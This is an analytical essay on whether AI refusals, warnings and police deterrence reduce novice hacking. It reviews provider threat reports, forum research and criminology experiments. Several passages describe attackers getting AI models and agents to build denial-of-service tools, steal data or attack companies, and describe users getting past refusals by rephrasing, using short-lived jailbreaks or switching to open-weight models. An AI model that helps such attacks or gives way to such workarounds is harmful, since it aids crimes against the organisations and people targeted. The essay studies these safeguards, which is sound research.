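Talos, the security research arm of the technology company Cisco, found more evidence that AI multiplies an attacker's existing skill when it analysed prompt logs that attackers had left on computers. Novices produced malicious tools that worked but did little, and they couldn't improve them, while skilled users built far more capable systems. Research on hacking forums has also found that AI gives novices little benefit.

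One novice in the logs wanted a tool for denial-of-service attacks, the kind the 15-year-old gamer has in mind. He understood little about programming and told the model that he was testing his own network. The model built the basic tool, then began to object as his real purpose became clear, and kept objecting while he tried to get it to fix faults. The refusals didn't stop him from getting the tool, but they made it harder to repair. He also seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions already, which he could use to send attack traffic.

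Another user, whom Talos rates as a junior-to-intermediate security tester, had an agent try about 1.9 million passwords against a website, and none worked. A model can produce a great deal of activity for someone with little skill, so counting attempts would badly overstate how much it helps them.

The Addis Ababa hacker is harder to explain this way, since he had little skill for AI to amplify and still got into 14 companies. One possible explanation is that agents let unskilled attackers break into poorly defended targets, while breaking into better-defended ones and making money still require skill. That would also fit the South Korean case, but it is a guess based on a handful of people.

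### What providers saw and blocked

Anthropic's threat report, which covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, argues that sophisticated attacks no longer require skilled attackers. In one case, a lone French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, media and think tanks, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The activist ran the campaign for a month using access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers.

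Other cases involve people suspected of working with ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment. They often gave Claude a general goal and let it work out the details, without necessarily understanding the systems they were in. But some of them also ran elaborate operations themselves, so they weren't novices. Two computing students at a Chinese university who took part in an espionage operation weren't novices either. One had been an intern at a security company.

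Anthropic says it disrupted all of these operations and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, but in several cases the attackers had already taken data. The company found no malicious hacking on its more capable Fable and Mythos models, and it says safeguards greatly reduce what Mythos-class models will do for an attacker. Limited access or higher prices might also partly explain why it found none.

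Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and new, and it says they aren't typical misuse. They would not include a 14-year-old who asks for a password-stealing program, gets a refusal and closes the window.

Providers occasionally learn what happened after a refusal. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) describes a user whom ChatGPT refused to help with a propaganda campaign. The user came back weeks later to edit a report indicating that the campaign had gone ahead, probably with models running on local computers. The user was a propagandist with official backing, so the case is weak evidence about teenagers, and OpenAI learned of this only because the user returned.

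### Why arrests can't show how common this is

A teenager who asks an AI model for help with an attack, is refused and gives up has usually committed no offence, so the police never hear about it. Arrest records and case files therefore cover cases where the model didn't refuse or the refusal didn't stop the attacker. They would look much the same whether refusals stopped one in ten would-be attackers or nine in ten.

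Police cases leave out most of the crime. Only 15 of the roughly 90 South Korean victims had reported a breach, and the investigation began because one of them complained. The people police catch may also be unusually careless, like the hacker who gave his CV to his AI agent. The logs that Talos studied have the same bias, since they come from people who left them where others could find them.

Unsolved attacks don't provide the missing evidence, because a novice and a state-backed team can now leave similar traces, and the quality of an attack no longer reveals much about the attacker. Investigators found traces of the tool that the South Korean suspect used in a series of attacks on the country's banks, but Lee (2026) reported in *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* that the attacker remained unidentified. Microsoft says that a group linked to China has used the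 same tool against hundreds of organisations.

News reports are also vague about what the AI contributed, as the Rakuten case shows. Chat records could make this clearer by showing what a user asked for and what the model declined, though not what the user would have managed alone. Prosecutors in Sydney want to use a 40-year-old man's conversations with ChatGPT as evidence that the chatbot wrote scripts for him to download almost 9,000 sensitive court documents, according to Information Age's *Sydney man allegedly used ChatGPT in court data breach* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyer says he asked the chatbot whether what was done was unauthorised.

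### What an experiment would have to compare

Researchers can estimate *H₀* with a controlled experiment, but not from case files. They would give novices the same hacking tasks on practice systems and randomly assign each novice to one of three conditions: web search only, a model with its usual safeguards, or the same model with its safeguards removed. Suppose 20 percent succeed with web search, 30 percent with the guarded model and 50 percent with the unguarded one. The unguarded model's uplift over web search is 30 percentage points, and the safeguards remove 20 of them.

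A study needs to include a guarded model because comparing only web search with an unguarded model measures the danger but not how much of it refusals remove. AISI's 20,000 tests measured how much harmful help models gave, but no novices tried to use that help. Arrests and recovered logs have no comparison group, so any estimate of uplift from them is an inference.

Even a good experiment would differ from real crime. Volunteers on a practice system face no risk of arrest, and they may give up sooner than a teenager who wants revenge, or persist longer because they are paid. Success on a practice system also isn't the same as harm, as the South Korean group's single payment of 300,000 won shows.

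Results also go out of date. A novice who used a chatbot in early 2025 typically had to run the code, read the error messages and go back for advice, as the Kaikatsu Club suspect reportedly did. That took patience and some understanding, and many beginners would have given up. An agent can run the code, find the fault and try again on its own. An experiment that gave novices only a chatbot would not measure some of the help that agents now provide.

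The change was already under way in August 2025, when Anthropic described an extortionist who had Claude Code scan thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses. By September 2026 the company reported that AI had carried out or coordinated most of the hacking operations described in its new report, and that anyone could download software that automates much of the process. Arrests also lag behind these changes. Police arrested the Bandai Channel suspect eight months after the attack, so a case that made the news in July 2026 shows what a teenager could do with the ChatGPT of November 2025.

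Newer models don't necessarily give novices more help in practice, because providers can also strengthen safeguards, and defenders use AI to find and fix flaws. But if agents have raised *H₁* while the alternatives have stayed much the same, a refusal in late 2026 can prevent more harm than one a year earlier. If novices can get equally capable agents elsewhere, *H₀* has risen too, and the refusal may prevent no more harm than before.

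## How refusals add effort

Uplift sets an upper limit on the harm that refusals can prevent. Anyone can ask again after the model declines, so how much harm refusals prevent depends on what people do next. Situational crime prevention doesn't require stopping every offender, so a refusal that some people get round is still useful if the effort of trying again puts off enough others.

### After the model declines

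A 16-year-old who asks a chatbot for a program that steals passwords will need many answers, whereas a young gamer who wants to knock a rival offline needs only one. If the chatbot refuses, the teenager can rephrase the request, give up, or switch to another tool. Rephrasing may lead to a second refusal or to some code. The code will probably fail the first time it runs, and when the teenager returns with the error message, the model has another chance to refuse.

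Thinking up new wording after each refusal takes perhaps a minute. That is trivial to someone who badly wants the program, but it may be enough to stop someone who is only half interested.

Some people stop after a chatbot refuses. In *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations*, Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz (2024) studied conversations from a free website where about 210,000 people tried out chatbots between April and August 2023. Requests for sexual, violent or harassing material often came at the start of a conversation. Later messages were often milder, partly because the chatbots had declined many of these requests and the users had ended the conversation there. The researchers don't say how often this happened, and a user who closed one conversation could have opened another. The requests weren't about hacking, and most of the models were small.

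People dislike refusals. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 participants rate a chatbot's replies over 18 exchanges. Participants were less satisfied with refusals than with wrong answers, even though they noticed that the wrong answers were less accurate. Giving a reason made refusals more acceptable when they were rare but not when they were frequent. But this chatbot refused because it lacked the information, not because a request was harmful, and the researchers measured satisfaction, not persistence. It is only a guess that dissatisfied users also give up sooner.

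### How small obstacles sort people

Clymer and colleagues measure the effort that safeguards add in days of extra work. Another way is to count the people who drop out.

Suppose a project takes five steps, and the model refuses 40 percent of the time at each step. A novice gives up after 30 percent of refusals and otherwise finds a way past. The novice then has a 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 chance of quitting at each step and a 0.88 chance of getting through it. The chance of getting through all five is 0.88⁵, or about 53 percent. A more determined user, who gives up after only 5 percent of refusals, has a 0.98 chance of getting through each step and finishes about 90 percent of the time. With *n* steps, a refusal rate *p* and a quitting rate *q*, the share who finish is (1 − *pq*)ⁿ.

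A novice and a determined user face the same model, and neither is likely to quit at any one step. Over five steps, though, refusals cause almost half of the novices to quit but only a tenth of the determined users.

The numbers above are invented. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports that refusals made up about 2.5 percent of replies on the website that Schneider and colleagues studied, and under 1 percent in another large collection of chats. Most of those conversations were presumably harmless, so the rate for a criminal project should be higher. It could even exceed 40 percent, since AISI found closed models consistently refused its fraud requests. Nobody seems to have measured how often people give up when their hacking requests are refused.

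The calculation also assumes that the outcome of one step doesn't affect the next, which is its least realistic assumption. Someone who finds a way past one refusal may be able to use it again, and the later steps would then hardly be obstacles. The table shows how much the result depends on this assumption and on other details.

| Change to the example | Novices who finish | Determined users who finish |
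|---|---|---|
| No change | 53% | 90% |
| The model also refuses 40% of rephrased requests | 40% | 85% |
| Getting past one refusal opens every later step | 72% | 95% |
| Only one of the five steps can trigger a refusal | 88% | 98% |
| The model refuses 2.5% of the time | 96% | 99% |

Novices also differ from one another. If half of them have a 60 percent chance of quitting after each refusal and the other half never quit, the average chance is still 30 percent, but 63 percent of all novices finish. The impatient ones tend to drop out in the early steps, leaving people whom refusals don't stop. Fatigue and account bans have the opposite effect, because they make a fourth refusal more likely to end the project than a first.

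"Finishing" here only means getting the model's help, and someone who finishes may still lack a target. The calculation also counts everyone who quits as a success for refusals, which is wrong if they turn to another tool.

### What people write on hacking forums

The best evidence on how would-be hackers experience safeguards is what they tell each other. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from hacking forums and chat channels for threads that mentioned AI. They kept the 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 10 December 2025.

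Two researchers read about 3,200 of these threads closely. They chose 300 at random and 300 from across the range of topics. They used a language model running on their own computers to pick out the other 2,603 as being about "vibe coding", which means describing a program in plain words and letting AI write it. They warn that this last group is misleading on its own because it overrepresents a fairly small set of long discussions about coding.

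They also had the language model label threads in which AI had helped somebody overcome a barrier. It labelled only 106, and the labels were almost always wrong, so the researchers didn't use them. They later extended the collection to 10 July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads, and drew a new sample of 575 to read.

The title of Hughes and colleagues' paper refers to two possible futures. In a "stand-alone complex", AI agents would run most of a criminal business, so one person could do the work of a gang. In "vibercrime", chatbots would bring in more beginners without changing how the business works. The researchers found elements of both but no upheaval.

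Novices gained little from "Dark AI", models that sellers advertised as stripped of safeguards or retrained for crime. Many forum members asked for free access, but hardly anyone then described doing anything useful with the models. The apparent developers of one such product conceded that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Dupont and colleagues also found little successful use of custom criminal models in a smaller set of threads.

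Novices already had scripts that other people had written and tested. A chatbot's code was harder for them to use, because they had to know which part was broken before they could ask the chatbot to fix it. Experienced programmers could do that, and for them chatbots mostly replaced searching the web for error messages.

Early on, members had some success getting mainstream chatbots to answer forbidden questions. From late 2024, they complained that working jailbreaks were hard to find and usually lasted a week or a few days. Discussion moved to open-weight models, where a jailbreak keeps working, but those models were slower and less useful, and they needed powerful hardware.

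Coding assistants spread from January 2026, about the same time as in the software industry. Members mostly used Claude for the ordinary programming that an illegal business needs. Skilled members benefited, while beginners complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. Others finished a program with AI's help but couldn't make money from it.

Forum members also wanted human company. One of them, annoyed by machine-written posts, wrote "I come here for human interaction". Hughes and colleagues think people have exaggerated the role of jailbroken chatbots in teaching hacking, because beginners value the friends and identity they gain as much as the knowledge. This fits social learning theories of crime.

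### Why leaky safeguards might still help

Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards do some good even where people can get round them fairly easily. They admit that this conclusion may seem odd coming from critics of the AI industry.

The argument that refusals add effort is mostly about scale. A jailbreak that works for a week gives one person enough time to write a script, but it's a poor basis for a business. A seller who relied on jailbreaks would have to find a new one every few days and keep customers happy in between. A tutorial would go out of date before many novices had read it. The AI company also has to keep closing gaps, but each fix forces everyone who relied on the old method to start again.

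The clearest example concerns images rather than hacking. In 2023 a forum member was selling fake nude pictures of women for a dollar each. People would have had little reason to pay if any chatbot made such pictures on request, so the trade suggests that safeguards were keeping unskilled users out. In early 2026 the Grok image generator on the social network X made it easy for people to produce sexualised images of real people without their consent, and many did. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking the prices of such services as a rough measure of how well safeguards work.

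The researchers don't think safeguards can deter motivated attackers. The University of Edinburgh's announcement of the study, *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, goes further than the paper when it reports "significant effects in reducing harm". The forum posts are good evidence that safeguards slow people down and annoy them, but they don't show how many crimes this prevented.

### Testing the case for friction

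Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that public forums can't show what people do alone, and add that some communities may have moved to Discord, Telegram and YouTube. A 14-year-old experimenting alone with a chatbot may never post anywhere.

AI companies can see some of these private users. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used Claude to develop malware. The company gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible impact. The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the period to 56 percent in the second. More low- and mid-skill users were asking for help with live attacks as well as preparation.

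Technical skill had only a weak correlation, 0.28, with the rest of the risk score. This may not contradict the forum study, in which who benefited depended largely on skill, because Anthropic chose accounts with enough detail about what the users did and so probably left out novices who gave up after a refusal. Similarly, height may be only weakly related to scoring among professional basketball players, even though it matters for getting onto a team.

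Guru and colleagues say that better detection may have contributed to the rise in risk. Their score also measures how worrying an account is, not whether its attacks succeeded. Still, all 832 users got some help before Anthropic banned them, despite any refusals they met.

Another difficulty is that much of the forum study relies on what members did not write. Hughes and colleagues reasonably argue that a real breakthrough should have produced guides and products for sale, because anyone with a reliable way to turn novices into hackers could gain status and customers by advertising it. They found almost no such guides or products.

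Yet they interpret silence differently elsewhere. Discussion of using AI to write articles for spam websites peaked early and then declined, which they take as a possible sign that the method had started to work well. They can point out that people reported success with spam articles before the discussion declined, but never reported success with hacking. Silence about jailbreaks is especially hard to interpret. Anyone with a working method has good reason to keep it quiet, because publicity might lead the company to block it. Some people who ask for jailbreaks just enjoy breaking things, so the demand for them overstates how much crime refusals are hindering.

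The biggest problem is that novices may have failed because they lacked skill, whether or not a model refused them. The Dark AI products offer a comparison, since they were supposed to have no safeguards. If refusals had been the main obstacle, novices should have done well with these products, and they didn't. The comparison is rough, though, because some of the products were also much weaker than ChatGPT. One ran on GPT-J, a small open-weight model, and a novice who failed with it might have done much better with a leading model that never refused.

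An experiment in biology gives some idea of how much effort refusals add. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 people with little experience of complex biology experiments worked on hard biosecurity questions for up to 13 hours. Those with access to several leading models were right more than 17 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for those who had only the internet. Nearly 90 percent of the people with models did not indicate any trouble with safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current safeguards barely hinder this kind of use.

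That figure has the same weakness as the forum evidence, since it counts people who didn't mention a problem. Most people who did the written tasks were also hourly staff with little reason to quit, and some participants had experience writing prompts for models. In the terms of the worked example, the quitting rate was probably close to zero from the start. The experiment may be a good guide to what a determined person can get from a model, but it provides little evidence about half-interested teenagers.

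Zhang and colleagues suggest that a misleading answer may deter people better than a refusal. A refusal is easy to recognise, so a determined user immediately tries something else, while a false but plausible answer can waste hours. Users might even prefer the false answer, since Nahar and colleagues' participants were happier with wrong answers than with refusals. But a model can't reliably tell who is asking, so false answers would also waste the time of students with legitimate questions.

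### How the arrests fit in

Police keep arresting teenagers who used ChatGPT, even though novices appear to gain little from AI. Part of the explanation is that the teenagers who wrote the programs in the Japanese cases seem to have had some skill already, so their benefiting from AI would be consistent with the forum study. The amateur in Addis Ababa is harder to explain, as is a small group that used Claude and ChatGPT to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government records. That case became public in February 2026, and GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, described the group as "unsophisticated hackers".

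These cases involve individuals, whereas Hughes and colleagues looked for a change in the cybercrime economy as a whole. A few very damaging individuals could easily go unnoticed in the study's 175,290 forum threads. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes the attacks in the company's September 2026 threat report as cheaper rather than new, which is compatible with both the arrests and the forum posts.

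Preventing most novices from hacking also does not prevent most of the damage. Suppose refusals stop 99 novices out of 100. The one who keeps going is likely to be the most persistent, and with an agent that person might attack dozens of organisations. The number of young people who commit an offence would fall much further than the number of victims. This could still be a great success for a programme meant to keep teenagers out of trouble, but it would do less to protect a hospital's patient records.

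The evidence may also be going out of date. Coding assistants only became popular on the forums in January 2026, and Hughes and colleagues have a much smaller sample for the months since then than for the earlier years.

### Requests that look like ordinary work

A refusal can add effort only if a request triggers one. Criminals need web pages, databases and servers, as lawful businesses do, and much of the code is identical. One forum member spent an hour looking for a script that would download e-mails and send back a list of their subject lines before ChatGPT produced one that worked the first time. Nothing in such a request shows whose e-mails they are. Hughes and colleagues point out that experienced programmers who use a chatbot for this kind of help may not need a jailbreak.

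Work with both lawful and harmful uses is called "dual-use". In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI researchers had a model sort users' requests into definitely benign, definitely malicious, and unclear, which covers requests that may look innocent but could serve a malicious purpose. The model saw only the conversation, which may look exactly the same whether the user is a student or a careful criminal.

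Safeguards are unusually well suited to stopping fake nude pictures because the harm is visible in the picture itself. Code that tests passwords is harder to judge because it looks the same whether or not the person running it owns the system.

Refusals probably affect novices more than experts, although nobody seems to have tested this. Novices tend to ask for a finished criminal tool, while experienced programmers ask for the parts, because that is how they normally work. If the model refuses a novice at 40 percent of steps and a determined expert at 10 percent, 53 percent of novices finish, compared with more than 97 percent of experts. That suits a measure aimed at novices, but it means the safeguards barely hinder the people who seem to gain most from AI.

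Agents may reduce the effect of refusals on novices as well. Someone who gives an agent a single goal and lets it work out the steps makes one request instead of five. If the model checks only that request, 88 percent of novices finish instead of 53 percent. But a provider can also check what the agent does along the way. On its most capable models, Anthropic now blocks some plainly prohibited activities, such as developing ransomware or taking data in bulk. It also sends riskier dual-use work through a verification programme for security professionals.

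A provider could instead refuse more of the unclear requests, but this would increase over-refusal, the refusal of legitimate requests. Suppose a model receives 10,000 questions about flooding a network with traffic, and 10 of them come from people who intend to attack someone. If it refuses all 10,000 and 30 percent of the would-be attackers give up, it stops three of them and turns away 9,990 people who had done nothing wrong.

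## How warnings and the risk of being caught deter

A warning hinders innocent users much less than a refusal does. A model could explain to a student how network flooding works and add that flooding someone else's connection is a crime. It could also give this warning when it refuses.

A refusal without a warning takes away one tool, and its effect ends when the user finds another. A warning gives the user information that still applies when they switch tools. If the 15-year-old gamer leaves the chatbot for a booter, they will know that using it is illegal and may wonder whether anyone is monitoring it. A warning could also make more people give up immediately. In the earlier five-step example, a warning that raised the novices' quitting rate from 30 to 40 percent would cut the share who finish from 53 to 42 percent.

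The 40 percent figure is invented. The evidence below comes from search adverts, decoy computers and decoy websites, so applying it to a chatbot's refusal is an inference.

### Certainty and severity

Deterrence theory assumes that people weigh the punishment they expect against what they hope to gain. If someone thinks the chance of being caught is *p* and the punishment has severity *S*, the expected punishment is *p* × *S*. By this formula, doubling the sentence deters as much as doubling the chance of arrest. But real offenders seem to care more about the chance of being caught, as Clarke reports from interviews and the criminologist Daniel Nagin concludes from decades of research. They act on their own estimate of that chance, which may be far from the true figure.

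Psychologists have generally found that adolescents give more weight than adults to immediate rewards and less to later consequences, especially when friends are watching. A criminal record that might keep them from getting a job in five years does little to deter teenagers who want to win a match tonight. Those who think the police won't pursue small offences also have little reason to fear even a long sentence, because they see almost no chance of being caught.

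Research on booters also suggests that punishing a few people publicly is an unreliable deterrent. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) found that news of prosecutions and sentences had no consistent effect on the number of denial-of-service attacks. In December 2017, for example, a British court gave a 19-year-old a suspended sentence for offences connected with a large booter. Attacks worldwide were about 24 percent lower than expected for three weeks, but attacks on American and German targets did not clearly change. The paper also cites a study of online drug markets in which revenue seemed to rise after a high-profile sentence.

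Research on safety labels seems to find the opposite. According to the review by Prichard and colleagues, people judge a hazard more by how bad an accident would be than by how likely it is. A confident 20-year-old may ignore the label on a lawnmower but read the one on a chainsaw. One possible explanation is that a chainsaw injures a careless user at once, whereas an offender is punished only if the police find them.

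### The British search adverts

The most encouraging evidence for warnings comes from Britain. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency paid Google to show adverts to people in the UK who searched for booters and related terms. *Alerting consciences to reduce cybercrime* (Moneva, Leukfeldt and Klijnsoon, 2022) quotes two of them, "DDoS is illegal" and "DDoS is an offence in the UK". A DDoS (distributed denial of service) attack uses many computers at once. People who clicked reached a page about the attacks, their consequences for victims and perpetrators, and legal ways to use an interest in computing.

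The campaign was small and cost a few thousand pounds in total. Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023) report in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* that the adverts appeared about 12,700 times and drew 517 clicks in January 2018.

Collier and colleagues counted attacks using decoy servers. Many booters forge the victim's address on small requests to badly configured servers, which then send much larger replies to the victim. The decoys posed as such servers and recorded the intended victims. These records showed the victim's country but not the attacker's. The researchers argue that the two are often the same, based partly on the daily peak in attacks, which follows the victims' time zone.

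They scaled the British and American counts so that both started at 100 in June 2016, then fitted a straight line to each period.

| Period | Slope for UK targets | Slope for US targets |
|---|---|---|
| January to December 2017 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| While the adverts ran | −0.1 | 6.8 |

Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while those on American targets grew faster than before. Attacks on French, German, Dutch, Polish and Russian targets also kept rising until at least April 2018. Attacks on British targets began growing again in August, about two months after the adverts ended, starting with a large spike.

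Collier and colleagues call this a "clear and lasting reduction", though the pause lasted only seven or eight months. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) write in *Assessing the Aftermath* that the apparent effect vanished shortly after the adverts stopped. Several researchers worked on both papers.

The 2019 paper also contains a more formal model, a negative binomial regression, which suits counts that vary a great deal from week to week. In simplified form it is:

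ln(expected attacks) = *a* + *b* × week + seasonal terms + *c* × intervention

The seasonal terms account for the month and for Easter, because attacks rise in school holidays. The intervention variable is 1 in the weeks when a police action might have had an effect and 0 otherwise, so *c* measures the difference between actual attacks and the number predicted from trend and season. For the sentencing in December 2017, *c* was −0.275, which means 24 percent fewer attacks than predicted, since e^−0.275 is about 0.76.

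The researchers didn't include the adverts in this model. Their evidence that the adverts worked is the comparison of slopes, and they reported no test of whether chance could explain the difference. Other events in Britain may also have contributed. The court passed that sentence only days before the campaign began, although the sentence's apparent effect on British targets lasted just three weeks. The agency was also visiting young people at home and running workshops for them during that period.

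If the adverts did work, they may have done so by removing an excuse, in Clarke's terms, rather than through fear. Collier and colleagues doubt that the adverts changed how users calculated risk. Booter users tell each other that booting is harmless and practically legal, and the adverts contradicted this for newcomers who had not yet started. A chatbot could remove the same excuse by telling the gamer that booting is a crime, without threatening anybody.

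### Seven European campaigns

Police in six other European countries then copied the idea, which let Moneva and Leukfeldt test it more rigorously. The Dutch police ran two campaigns in 2021. In December 2021, police in the Netherlands, Denmark, Finland, Norway, Portugal and Sweden each started a campaign with adverts that also warned about hacking and remote access trojans. The researchers evaluated seven of the eight campaigns, leaving out the third Dutch one because it started too soon after the second.

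They used the same network of decoys as the British study and more than two million recorded attacks. For comparison they chose Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain, where police had run no such campaign. Their method, called difference-in-differences, asks whether attacks changed more in a country with adverts than in similar countries over the same weeks:

ln(attacks) = country effect + week effect + *β* × adverts running + error

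The country effect accounts for lasting differences between countries, and the week effect for anything that affected all of them at once, such as Christmas. The remaining difference is *β*, which converts to a percentage change as (e^*β* − 1) × 100. The *p*-value in the table is the probability of a gap at least this large if the adverts had no effect.

| Campaign | Estimated change in attacks | *p*-value |
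|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, early 2021 | +6% | 0.65 |
| Netherlands, autumn 2021 | +30% | 0.03 |
| Denmark, winter 2021–22 | −27% | 0.11 |
| Finland, winter 2021–22 | +14% | 0.57 |
| Norway, winter 2021–22 | −7% | 0.74 |
| Portugal, winter 2021–22 | −36% | 0.02 |
| Sweden, winter 2021–22 | +3% | 0.84 |

Only two of the seven changes were statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level, an increase in the Netherlands and a decrease in Portugal. Even if no campaign had any effect, seven independent tests would have about a 30 percent chance of producing at least one false positive. The two results are therefore weak evidence that the adverts either encouraged or deterred attacks. Google ended the Norwegian campaign early for allegedly breaking its advertising rules.

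Moneva and Leukfeldt conclude that police shouldn't justify such adverts solely by their effect on crime. They suspect the British result was not robust, because it didn't recur in later data from the same source. They also suggest that the home visits, alone or together with the adverts, may have produced the British pause.

The adverts may have worked without the study detecting it. They reach people inside a country, but the decoys count attacks aimed at that country from anywhere. In one leaked booter database, 731 of 1,521 attacks on Dutch targets, or 48 percent, came from the Netherlands. If half of a country's attacks are domestic and adverts stop a fifth of them, the total falls by only 10 percent. The study could easily have missed a fall that small, since it couldn't distinguish even Denmark's 27 percent fall from chance. The trend in attacks also stayed level or turned downward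 during every campaign.

Police have kept using the adverts. The National Crime Agency launched another Google campaign in December 2024, aimed at young people looking for booters.

### Which wording people notice

The first Dutch campaign doubled as a test of wording. Moneva, Leukfeldt and Klijnsoon, the last of whom works for the Dutch police, chose 123 search terms connected with denial-of-service attacks and games. They rotated four adverts among the people who used them:

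- A *deterrent* advert said that a DDoS attack is a criminal offence.
- A *social* advert said that DDoS "ruins it for everyone" and asked whether the reader wanted friends to be unable to play because of a prank.
- An *informative* advert offered to explain the attacks and their effect on gaming.
- A *reorienting* advert said that losers use DDoS and suggested training to win fairly.

The adverts appeared 71,475 times and drew 4,457 clicks. The social advert drew significantly more clicks per appearance than the others, though the difference was small to medium in size. Half the adverts led to a formal police page and half to a more casual page from a gaming company. Visitors engaged with both pages about equally.

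Teenagers may care more about their friends' disapproval than about the law, which would fit social learning theories of crime. But a click shows interest in an advert, and someone who reads a plain statement of the law may be deterred without clicking. Moneva and Leukfeldt found no measurable fall in attacks during this campaign. Google also puts minors in its "unknown" age group, so the data can't show which advert worked best on 15-year-olds.

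### Warnings to people who have already broken in

Search adverts reach people who may only be curious. Other researchers have tested warnings on intruders who had already entered honeypots, which are decoy computers built to attract attacks. The best-known study is *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (2014), by David Maimon and three colleagues. "Restrictive" deterrence means that offenders carry on but do less, or act more cautiously, to limit the risk.

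Maimon and colleagues recorded 1,058 intrusions in an experiment with 86 decoy computers and 3,768 in another with 502. In both, some of the computers displayed a warning once an intruder got in, and the rest did not. The warning significantly shortened intrusions, but it didn't make intruders leave immediately or reduce the number of intrusions. For repeated intrusions, the effect was weaker on computers with a fast connection, which may be more useful to an attacker.

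Maimon told START, a research consortium at the University of Maryland, that the findings should apply to most computers, but not to government or bank networks, which attract more sophisticated hackers. That would be encouraging for a measure aimed at novices, though the experiments didn't identify the intruders.

Testa, Maimon and colleagues (2017), in *Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers*, examined what intruders did once inside a computer. According to the commentary *Ruminations on Warning Banners, Deterrence, and System Intrusion Research* (2017), the researchers varied whether intruders saw a warning and whether intruders had an administrator's powers or an ordinary user's, then checked whether they entered commands to look around the system or to change who could use its files. According to Moneva and colleagues, the warning reduced only certain types of command.

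The warning's wording may have been part of the problem. Prichard and colleagues reproduce a banner that they trace to Testa's paper and consider neither clear nor concise. It uses more than 80 words to warn that unauthorised access is prohibited, that offenders face "criminal and civil penalties", and that administrators monitor use and may pass evidence to the police. An intruder who doesn't read English fluently might well skip it.

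Later experiments have mostly confirmed that warnings don't stop people from coming back. One replication also found shorter intrusions, but later work disputed that result. A more basic objection is that many of the "intruders" may have been automated programs. Warnings can't deter a program, so any difference in its behavior between computers with and without a warning isn't evidence of deterrence. Automated visits also weaken the null results, because thousands of them could hide a real effect on the few human intruders.

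### Warnings before the act

The clearest positive results come from people who had not yet done anything wrong. Prichard and colleagues set up a realistic men's fitness website with an advert for a fake pornography site that contained no pornography. The advert promised a legal genre that plays on the performers' youth, which the researchers used as a stand-in for illegal images of children. A computer randomly sent visitors who clicked either straight to the site's entrance page or to a message first, and the researchers recorded how many then tried to enter.

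| Message | Visitors | Tried to enter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 73% |
| "Police may get IP addresses to track users" | 81 | 51% |
| The same, with a picture of an arrest | 117 | 35% |
| An offer of support for people worried about their pornography use | 120 | 40% |
| The same, with a picture of a man thinking | 137 | 47% |

Every message reduced the number who went on. The picture of an arrest seemed to strengthen the police message, as deterrence theory would predict. But an offer of help with no threat did about as well, which surprised the researchers. Perhaps any interruption gives people a moment to reconsider, or an offer of help also makes them feel noticed.

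In a second experiment, the fake site invited 528 men to share sexual images of their girlfriends. Some of the men saw a warning, in the name of Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, that uploading images of underage girls was illegal. Of the men who saw no warning, 60 percent continued, compared with 43 percent of those who saw the text alone and 38 percent of those who saw it with an animation.

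These trials avoid some of the weaknesses of the other studies. The researchers assigned the messages at random and measured a decision instead of a click on an advert or a national total. The visitors had come for something else and followed a link, so they resemble a teenager who is idly wondering about an attack. But the visitors were adults, and the acts were legal or only possibly illegal. The trials also recorded only a first encounter with a warning, so they don't show whether people later found similar material elsewhere.

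A study of risky software, described in the same review, suggests that warnings of harm to the user may be more persuasive than threats of punishment. Ten percent of users declined to install the software when they saw no warning. That rose to 34 percent when a message said the software broke security policy, 44 percent when it said the software was illegal and its use was being monitored, and 63 percent when it said the software could harm the user. A model could truthfully give a similar warning to a teenager downloading a remote access trojan, because some free hacking tools infect their users' computers. The users in the study were protecting themselves, however, and a booter customer faces less danger of that kind.

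### Fake booters

Police can also make offenders feel less safe without catching more of them. Before an international operation against booters in December 2022, the National Crime Agency set up fake booter websites. Anyone who tried to sign up for attacks got a warning instead, and the agency got their details. It revealed the scheme in March 2023. In The Record's *UK National Crime Agency reveals it ran fake DDoS-for-hire sites*, an officer said that users of booter sites "can't be sure who is actually behind them". The agency declined to say how many other fake sites it had.

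The aim was to raise users' estimate of *p* in the formula. Police could not arrest every customer of every booter, but one fake site among many casts some doubt on all of them. Users who have to guess which sites belong to the police may find the whole market less attractive.

According to traffic data available to Vu and colleagues, the fake sites drew 7,001 visits over about two months. Visits peaked at 1,234 on 30 December 2022, and interest largely disappeared about a week later. On HackForums, a large forum popular with novices, some members warned others to avoid booters because of the traps. Vu and colleagues also found that members were more worried about arrest than five years earlier, when they tended to mock the skill of British police. Far fewer now claimed that booting was legal or that nobody cared about it.

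The fake sites provide some of the best evidence that police can change what novices believe, but that evidence rests on a small number of relevant posts. The sites also coincided with website seizures, arrests, search adverts and posts by the agency, so nobody can say how much they contributed. Beliefs may have changed more than behaviour, since the global number of attacks returned to its earlier level within about six weeks.

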